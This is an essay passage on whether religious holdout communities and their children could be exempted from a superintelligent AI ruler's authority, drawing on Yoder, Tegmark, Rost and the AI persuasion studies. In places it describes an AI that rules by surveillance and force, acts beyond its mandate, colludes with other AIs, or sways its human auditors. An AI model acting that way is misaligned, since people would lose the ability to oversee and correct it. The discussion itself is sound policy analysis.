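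Alexander considers dealing with children UniGov's most important job. His example is a girl born to conservative Christian colonists who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a ticket and fly out free of charge the next day. UniGov burns the city down if anyone uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep her from leaving.

He doesn't think this is enough, because an abused child may not know that she can leave, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. A UniGov representative also teaches every child a compulsory class about the other communities, which includes directions to the nearest place to ask for a ticket.

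The embassy would solve two of the problems with letting children go to court. A girl wouldn't need to find a lawyer, and she wouldn't have to keep living with the parents she had defied. But Alexander sets no minimum age, so a nine-year-old angry about her chores could apparently board the plane. It is also unclear whether shunning counts as coercion. If it does, UniGov would have to abolish one of the main forms of Amish discipline, and if it doesn't, a girl who leaves may still lose her family.

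The compulsory class is an exception to UniGov's rule that a colony controls what information comes in from outside. The exception is justified, since a right to leave is of little use to a child who has never heard of it. But Alexander wants the class to give a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", which the parents in *Mozert* would have said no government teacher could provide.

### Sectors under a benevolent dictator

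In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark gives an AI much of the wizard's role. He describes a dozen possible futures and asks readers which they would prefer, without recommending any. In "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligence governs the Earth and has ended poverty and disease. Everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate, punish or kill them. Most people in this scenario think the arrangement is a good one.

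In one scenario, an AI divides the planet into sectors because people want different lives. One sector offers parties and another offers the best possible education. Many sectors each follow the rules of a particular religion, and in a traditional sector people grow their own food without having to fear famine or illness.

Universal rules forbid people to harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector may add local rules, which the AI also enforces. Someone who breaks a local rule can accept the punishment or leave that sector forever. Tegmark's example is two women who fall in love in a sector that jails people for homosexuality. They can go to prison, or move away and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. People are "initially free" to move between sectors whenever they like, but banishment or a stay in the prison sector can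 limit that freedom.

The AI gives all children a minimum basic education, wherever they are born. It teaches them about humanity as a whole and tells them they are free to visit or move to other sectors. Visiting improves on Alexander's class because a girl from a farming sector could spend a month among engineers before deciding anything. That is much more than most Amish teenagers see during Rumspringa.

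The AI would also protect children from some of the worst harms they can suffer at home. McClure found Amish families that had hidden sexual abuse from the police for years. An AI that sees nearly everything and punishes anyone who harms another person would make such abuse almost impossible to hide. It would presumably also stop parents from smacking their children, because Tegmark says that one human punishing another breaks the universal rule.

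In other ways, a child in a pious sector could be worse off than an Amish child. An Amish district can impose nothing worse than exclusion, and only on people who joined as adults, whereas a pious sector can have the AI imprison people. Tegmark doesn't say whether a fourteen-year-old who breaks a religious rule gets the same choice as an adult. If she does, avoiding the punishment could mean losing her parents.

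In Tegmark's story, no sector is available to people who reject the AI's rule. A farmer in the traditional sector can do without modern machines, but he still wears the bracelet. Some people wish humans had more say over their society, but they keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

Even a religious community that accepted the AI's authority might not last, because this scenario includes population control, which people resent. Tegmark gives no figure, but suppose the limit were two children per couple. If 85 percent of children stayed, as among the Amish now, each couple would have an average of 1.7 children who remained as adults, and with 28 years between generations the community would halve in about 120 years. If easy travel lowered the share who stayed to 60 percent, the rate for Ohio's New Order Amish in 2005, the community would halve in about 38 years. A compulsory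 lesson about the alternatives would threaten a community under a birth limit much more than it would threaten the Amish today.

A couple who thought the limit unjust would have nowhere to take their complaint. Nozick set aside the question of how to control a central authority strong enough to do its job, and referred readers to the existing literature on checks and balances. That question is much harder to set aside when the authority is superintelligent. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even an AI able to predict every effect of its decisions would face a legitimacy problem, because people in an open society must be able to challenge important decisions through recognized procedures. By that standard, Tegmark's dictator is illegitimate however well it treats people.

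The same paper warns that an AI acting on its own judgment may force or nudge people with different values toward conformity. In Tegmark's scenario, more and more people move to sectors that offer almost any experience they want. If they know what they are giving up, the communities they leave have no obvious complaint. But the AI both designs the attractions and teaches the children about them, so it would be hard to tell a free choice from a successful nudge.

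### Who writes the lesson

The content of the compulsory lesson therefore matters a great deal, but Alexander and Tegmark say little about it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that an AI system can serve many users and collect many preferences yet impose one way of understanding the world on all of them. The paper calls one form of this failure "ontological flattening". It finds that pluralism is stronger when the communities affected help set the criteria, disagreements stay visible, and institutions let people revise earlier decisions.

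A lesson that accurately describes the Amish as people who don't own cars and leave school at 14 could still give a child no idea why anyone would want to live that way. Letting Amish churches write part of the lesson would help. Former members should write part of it too, since they know things about leaving that a bishop may prefer to leave out.

Brian Boyd would go further and give each tradition its own AI. His *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) borrows the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, which uses it for the choices cultures make about which technologies to accept. Boyd distrusts attempts to build one AI whose values suit everybody, because whoever builds it decides which options people get to consider. He would rather have researchers build several very wise AIs, such as an Orthodox Jewish one and a classical liberal one, and put them in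 conversation. A chatbot would decline to answer some moral questions until it had established which tradition the user wanted an answer from.

Boyd thinks decisions about technology are ultimately decisions about children, and notes that parents can refuse a child a phone more easily when her friends don't have one either. But he leaves these decisions to parents and their communities, and proposes no outside guarantee that a child will hear about other traditions. An AI tutor that tirelessly answered every question from within one faith might be more persuasive than any human teacher. A child with such a tutor would need Alexander's class more than an Amish child does today. The conversations between AIs could serve a similar purpose, if children were allowed to listen.

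### Declining the benefits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less interested in making room for refusal. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI helping to defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. He worries about an "opt out" problem, in rich and poor countries, because people who refuse these benefits could fall further and further behind. He doesn't think it would be right to coerce them, but he suspects that the problem will "peter out over time" and that AI can help speed this up. He hopes democracies will control powerful AI, so he is discussing people who refuse AI's benefits rather than its rule.

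The Amish are mixed evidence for his prediction, because their communities have lasted but some of what they refuse has changed. They have refused high school for generations while their numbers have kept growing. But many of their other refusals have faded, and some Amish who still refuse smartphones now call a chatbot on a flip phone.

Amodei writes that it is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and from there that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He also thinks people should have autonomy over their own lives, and expects simple intuitions like these to bring people together. These two intuitions conflict when parents refuse treatment for a child, as Sarah Hershberger's did. Better medicine would make such refusals harder to defend. Judge Lohn worried about imposing two years of painful chemotherapy on an unwilling family, and he would have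 worried much less if the cure had been a single harmless injection.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, many superintelligent AIs share the Earth with humans, and the only law protects private property. Some groups of people have banned enhanced humans and any machine as intelligent as a person from their zones, and have forbidden anyone there to sell land to non-humans. Tegmark compares their economy to that of the Amish, and says they live more comfortably than most people do today. But he suspects that even committed opponents of the technology might sell some land to save a sick child, which could break up the community.

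These human-only zones come closer to independence than anything in the benevolent dictatorship, because the AIs don't govern daily life inside them. They also do the least for children. Nobody has to teach a child about the other zones or pay for her to leave, and Tegmark notes that nothing in this system prevents violence or repression.

### Refusing AI at work and at school

Some religious people already want permission to avoid AI. In Front Porch Republic's *The Exemption Option* (2026), the historian Elizabeth Stice calls for a religious exemption from relying on AI in businesses, schools and government services. Some believers fear that AI is literally evil, and Stice cites the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who considers whether it might be the Antichrist. Others object to chatbots that act as friends or spiritual guides, or to how companies build AI, including their use of energy and copyrighted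 books. She suggests that objectors agree on a short statement of belief saying which uses of AI they can accept.

Stice doesn't make a detailed legal case but notes that American law already requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices, short of "undue hardship". That limit could make the exemption less useful over time. An employer can easily accommodate a bookkeeper who won't use AI while her colleagues still do some of the work by hand, but doing so could become an undue hardship once the whole office runs on AI. Stice herself says only that AI tools are not yet essential in all fields.

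At school, a parent would usually be the one asking for the exemption. After *Mahmoud*, a religious family would have a plausible claim against an AI tutor that discusses moral questions with young children, and a weaker one against a program that marks arithmetic. A child who stayed away from AI could be at a disadvantage if most jobs came to require skill with it. Stice doesn't discuss what should happen if a pupil wants to use the tools and her parents object.

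This kind of exemption is much more modest than exemption from an AI's rule. The bookkeeper is asking a human employer to let her work without a particular tool, and she can sue if the employer refuses. She remains subject to the same laws as her colleagues. A holdout community would deny that the AI had any right to make laws for it, and unless some human institution kept power over the AI, the AI itself would decide whether to let the community go.

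Government services fall somewhere between the two. A believer who wants a handwritten reply from an official who drafts letters with AI is objecting to a tool. But if the AI decides who gets a building permit, a believer who asks for a human decision is objecting to the AI's authority over him, even though a human government gave it that authority. An Amish farmer could run into this problem long before anyone had to live under a superintelligent ruler.

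## Which reasons for exemption survive under a superintelligent ruler

In *Yoder*, Burger did not consider a government far more intelligent than its citizens, and philosophers who write about superintelligent rule seldom discuss the case. Applying his reasons to a holdout community under such a government is therefore extrapolation, except where a named writer makes the argument. It helps to assume the ruler is competent and mostly well-meaning, since a hostile one would ignore exemptions.

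### What the ruler would lose

Wisconsin wanted high school to produce capable citizens and self-supporting adults. Both purposes would matter much less under a superintelligent ruler. A voter who knows little history can do little damage if an AI makes the final decisions, and people without a diploma won't become a burden if machines produce plenty for everyone. New York's concern about contagion would also carry less weight if the ruler could protect everyone outside the community from an outbreak inside it. On these points, a holdout community would have a stronger case than the Amish had in 1972.

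Burger's comparison of the Amish to medieval monks also becomes more relevant. If everyone else depended on one AI for food and medicine, a community that could manage without it would be a form of insurance. A few thousand farmers couldn't feed a city, but they would still know how to farm. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls a single governing AI a potential "catastrophic single point of failure" and thinks the wider system must be able to keep working if people have to switch that AI off, though Rost doesn't mention separatist communities.

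The value of holdouts as a backup for humanity is a good reason to welcome adults who refuse the ruler's help, but a poor reason to let a child go without medicine, because she didn't volunteer for that role. Because the ruler's other interests are so reduced, the argument for overriding parents rests almost entirely on the child's interests, which Burger gave the least attention.

### A loss that grows

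Burger thought the Amish were asking for little, since their children would miss "one, or at most two" years of school. The gap was small partly because he was writing in 1972. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an eighth-grade education still satisfied the law in at least six states that year, and less than 60 years earlier it had been enough in almost all states. The Amish had kept to the same level of schooling while the legal requirement rose.

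The gap between a holdout community and the outside world could keep widening even if the community never changed. Suppose its members use only the medicine of 2026 and live to about 80. A child born inside may lose ten years of life if people outside come to live to 90, and seventy if they come to live to 150. An exemption that deprived children of little when the ruler granted it could therefore come to deprive them of a great deal, even if no one broke its terms. Burger's argument, which relies on the loss being small, would then fail, and the community would need another one.

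The parents might answer that a life of 80 years is a full life and that giving their daughter one doesn't injure her. That is a reasonable answer if she can take the longer-life treatment as an adult, but it doesn't apply to a child who will die before she grows up.

### A child with a fatal illness

Imagine that Ruth is nine and lives in a community that accepts nothing the ruler has designed. She has a disease that will kill her within a year. A clinic a few miles away can cure it with one injection. The ruler invented the injection, and it has no serious side effects. Her parents love her, but they refuse it because they sincerely believe that accepting it would mean submitting to a false god.

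Ruth's parents bear a religious burden at least as heavy as Jonas Yoder's, and their refusal doesn't harm outsiders. But Ruth stands to lose about 70 years of ordinary life, and she can't reconsider at 18. Burger made an exception for decisions that "will jeopardize the health or safety of the child", so her parents would lose under his reasoning. Ruth also wouldn't face the long, painful treatment that troubled Judge Lohn in Sarah Hershberger's case.

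The parents would still suffer a real wrong by their own standards, since the authority they reject would have put something it made into their daughter's body. The ruler should therefore choose the least offensive method that works. A human doctor could give the injection or, if it worked nearly as well, an older treatment developed by human researchers. The ruler could also go ahead without the parents' signature, so they wouldn't have to take part in something they consider a sin. But the ruler couldn't make the neighbors treat Ruth as they did before.

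Ruth might say that she agrees with her parents. Justice Douglas thought courts could ask such children, and noted a survey that counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin. A superintelligence could easily interview every child in private. But Ruth has heard only one account of the injection, from the people she trusts most, and at nine she can hardly weigh it against her own death. At 15 her refusal would deserve much more respect. The argument for treating her would still be strong, because afterward she could repent of the cure and reject the ruler for the rest of her life.

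Now suppose the injection slows aging and works equally well at 20. Ruth can decide for herself as an adult, so the ruler has no good reason to overrule her parents. The case is hardest if the injection adds forty years of life but works only before age ten. Extra years, like reading, are useful in nearly any life, including an Amish farmer's. But a ruler allowed to impose whatever makes a life longer or better could impose almost anything. This is a reason to limit compulsion to preventing death and serious, permanent injury, even though some children would lose years they would later have wanted.

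### Losses that can be repaired

Two justices in *Yoder* disagreed about whether a child could make up for leaving school at 14. White could not say that Amish children would be unable to learn academic skills later. Douglas wrote that such a child would be "forever barred" from the modern world. A superintelligent ruler could settle the disagreement in White's favor by teaching chemistry to a thirty-year-old woman who had left school at 14, at her own pace, paying her rent while she studied, and certifying what she had learned. She could make up the ninth and tenth grades, the two years at issue in *Yoder*, and then finish high school.

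This answers much of Feinberg's objection to a short education. It also means that a more capable ruler has less reason to compel schooling and more reason to compel medicine.

Some educational losses would remain. An adult who never learned to read, or who speaks only the community's language, may not know what to ask for. A woman who leaves at 45 can study whatever she likes, but she can't get her twenties back, and her mother may still refuse to eat with her. These losses are a stronger reason to require basic education in childhood than to require high school.

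People who leave a community also need somewhere to go. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild 2025) treats the right as including both getting out of the community and entering the society outside. If the ruler governs everything outside, a person who has fallen out with her bishop can leave only by accepting the AI's rule. People who leave the Amish can join the Mennonites, and a former holdout would need a similar option, such as another community that refuses the ruler's authority but accepts its medicine.

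### Telling children about the outside without converting them

Tegmark's and Alexander's schemes both depend on a compulsory lesson about other ways to live. If a superintelligence teaches the lesson, children may leave their communities because it is so persuasive, even if they would have stayed after hearing the same facts from an ordinary teacher.

There is already evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had chosen the issues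 and prepared in advance. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mainly because it made so many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

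When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single lesson at 14 might therefore have little influence on a vow at 20. But under Alexander's scheme a girl can fly out the next day, when the effect is strongest. It would be safer to let any child take refuge outside at once but wait several months before treating the move as permanent. The experiments don't show what repeated conversations would do, and a ruler that taught children every day might keep the effect from fading.

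The participants were all adults talking to strangers about policy. Children may be easier to persuade, but beliefs they share with their whole family may be harder to change. A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than the models in these experiments, which date from 2025 and 2026.

Forbidding the ruler to persuade wouldn't solve the problem. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted people's opinions, though the chatbots had not been instructed to do so. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the facts correct. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the result its title describes, from an experiment with 1,968 people and the older model GPT-4. That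 result should worry religious parents more, because if the same is true of religion, even a balanced conversation would tend to weaken a child's faith.

AI can also be fairer than the people it replaces. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 AI summaries of news articles and found them much less slanted and less angry than the originals. The articles supported about 83 percent of the summaries' sentences. But the summaries also retold vivid stories in a flat, detached style. An account of Amish life in that style might contain no errors and still leave out what makes people love that life. Stolzenberg's point about *Mozert* applies here, because even a calm comparison of several faiths treats them as options.

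A lesson is better judged by whether a child would make the same decision with a different teacher than by whether it changes her, since no lesson can leave her exactly as she was. If she would still leave after hearing the same facts from a dull teacher, or after hearing an equally skilled advocate for staying, the facts and her own wishes probably decided it. If her answer changes with the advocate, the ruler has in effect chosen for her. An AI that can argue well for leaving can presumably argue just as well for staying, so the ruler could more or less set the number of children who leave.

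This is a reason to keep the ruler out of the classroom. Human teachers, including members and former members, could give a short lesson from a text that both groups had read. They would be less thorough than a superintelligence and would make mistakes, but a child could argue with them on more equal terms.

### Who could rule against the ruler

Wisconsin lost Yoder in its own supreme court and then in the U.S. Supreme Court, and its officials could not tell either court how to rule. A holdout community under a superintelligent ruler would need a judge equally independent of that ruler, and it is hard to say who that could be.

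Rost argues that theories of government implicitly assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Even if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors, judge their results and replace them. When a ruler's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, these checks all fail together, because each requires someone who can evaluate what the ruler has done. Rost reaches this conclusion about an AI with a limited mandate that people periodically renew and can formally revoke, and an AI with final authority would be even harder to check.

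The fathers in *Yoder* also faced a badly prepared opponent, since Wisconsin called no expert. A superintelligence could give the judge a study of every child in the community and a reply to every objection, and no human could verify most of this material. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related danger that an AI with bad aims could sway its auditors.

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests a partial remedy. Courts already limit the length of written arguments, and a court could restrict the ruler to a few pages, delivered slowly enough for human experts to check each claim. Limits like these removed the advantage of the models in the experiment, but a superintelligence might be able to persuade a court in fifty words.

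Judges would do best with narrow questions they could check themselves, such as whether Ruth has the disease or whether a girl who asked to leave is still in the community. They would do worst with the question of whether life there is good for children overall. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a secret program for scoring offenders' risk, provided it came with warnings and did not determine the sentence. This kind of compromise works only while judges can still form their own opinion.

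Rost also suggests having several superintelligent systems with different objectives check one another. A community could then take a complaint about one AI to another. That would be better than appealing to the ruler itself, but the community couldn't tell whether the AIs were colluding. It would also have to accept the second AI's authority to get relief from the first.

### An exemption that can be withdrawn

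Human governments withdraw exemptions too, as New York did in 2019. The Amish there could still sue, lobby legislators or move to another state. Moving has been a valuable last resort for Anabaptists for centuries, although Burger wrote in a footnote that the forced migration of religious minorities was one of the evils the First Amendment's religion clauses were meant to prevent. If one AI governs everywhere, a community that loses its exemption has nowhere to move.

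In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even a kind superintelligence would leave people unfree. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A pet allowed to roam the house still depends on its owner's goodwill. Sparrow argues that a promise of good behavior can't fix this, because people would need some way to resist the AI if it changed its mind. Pettit (2026) makes the same point about slavery in *Domination and Subordination*, where he says that a master's permission, however generous, never amounted to freedom. He notes that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged how republicans use this idea of freedom to decide what a state should do.

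Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good ruler stepping in for the right reasons. In Luck's example, the ruler should leave alone a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly but stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call the approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and worse if they don't.

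Luck's comparison shows why a religious community might refuse even a perfect AI. The Amish accept being under an authority they can't overthrow, but they could object that the AI claims an authority that belongs to God, and that objection would remain however kindly the AI ruled.

For everyone else in the community, the practical problem is planning. Parents who raise children to live without the ruler need the exemption to last for the children's whole lives. If the ruler withdraws it after thirty years, those children will be adults who have farms and vows but few skills for living any other way. And if the exemption depends on the ruler's good opinion, leaders may stop complaining about anything, a habit Sparrow expects in people who live at a superior's mercy.

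### New and secular holdouts

If the ruler required the long history that Burger wanted, every holdout community would fail, because none would have a three-century record of living apart from a superintelligence. Burger used that history mostly as evidence that the Amish were sincere and that their children turned out well. White expected such exemptions to involve "close and perhaps repeated scrutiny of religious practices", which courts prefer to avoid. A superintelligence could do this easily, and could judge a ten-year-old community without waiting to see how later generations turned out. But people who want nothing to do with the ruler would have to let it study them closely. Human inspectors who looked only at how the children were doing would be less accurate, but these communities would find them much easier to accept.

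Burger's distinction between the Amish's religious objections and Thoreau's philosophical ones would also be harder to defend. Its best defense is the wording of the First Amendment, which a new ruler would not have to keep. His worry about people setting their own standards would matter less too, once the ruler no longer needed everyone's work or votes.

People often have both religious and secular reasons for refusing AI. The objections that Elizabeth Stice collects for Front Porch Republic include the belief that people are made in God's image, as well as the loss of jobs, mass surveillance and the distance that chatbots put between people. A secular community might refuse the ruler because its members think human beings should govern themselves. This objection is at least as serious as most religious ones, and a fair ruler would treat the two alike.

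### Wide exemptions or a protected minimum

Adults who refuse the ruler's help have a strong claim to an exemption. The dispute is about their children. A policy could leave nearly everything to parents and their community, or it could guarantee every child a few things whatever the parents believe.

| Question | Wide exemption | Protected minimum for children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May parents end school at 14? | Yes | Yes, if the child has learned basic skills |
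| Who decides about a safe cure for a fatal illness? | The parents | The child gets the cure |
| Who decides about a treatment that works equally well at 20? | The parents, then the adult child | The parents, then the adult child |
| Who tells children about other ways to live? | The community, if it wishes | Human teachers, in a short required lesson |
| When can a child seek help outside? | When she grows up | At any age |
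| What is the worst likely failure? | Children die or grow up unable to leave | The list of guarantees keeps growing |

The case for a wide exemption starts from Burger's remark that nobody may assume "today's majority is 'right'" and the Amish wrong. A superintelligence is more likely than any majority to be right about which injection cures a disease, but knowing more doesn't entitle it to decide how people should live. Rost adds that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results.

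Defenders of a wide exemption can also argue that any minimum the ruler enforces will expand. Rost describes three ways in which a capable AI's powers grow: people hand it more tasks because it does the first ones well, it acts beyond its mandate in a crisis, and its mandate has vague boundaries. A rule about fatal illness could grow in all three ways, to cover serious illness, then unhappiness, then any upbringing the ruler thinks it could improve on. Burger rejected Wisconsin's claim to act as every child's guardian partly because the claim had no clear limit.

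The case for a minimum is that Ruth hasn't refused anything. Her parents' freedom to live without the ruler is valuable, but letting her die of a curable disease is a strange way to protect it. Luck's cigarette example supports a minimum, since nearly everyone would want someone to stop the burning, even someone with too much power.

Ruth's case seems decisive against a total exemption. The fear that the list will expand is a good reason to keep it short and concrete, so that human doctors and inspectors can tell whether someone has exceeded it. But it is a weak reason to have no list, because a ruler that would ignore a short list would presumably ignore an exemption too.

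Holdouts would also need a veto over additions. National parliaments in the European Union have a weaker power. If enough of them object that a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission must review the proposal but may still go ahead. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments. A similar right to object would do little for a few thousand farmers without governments supporting them.
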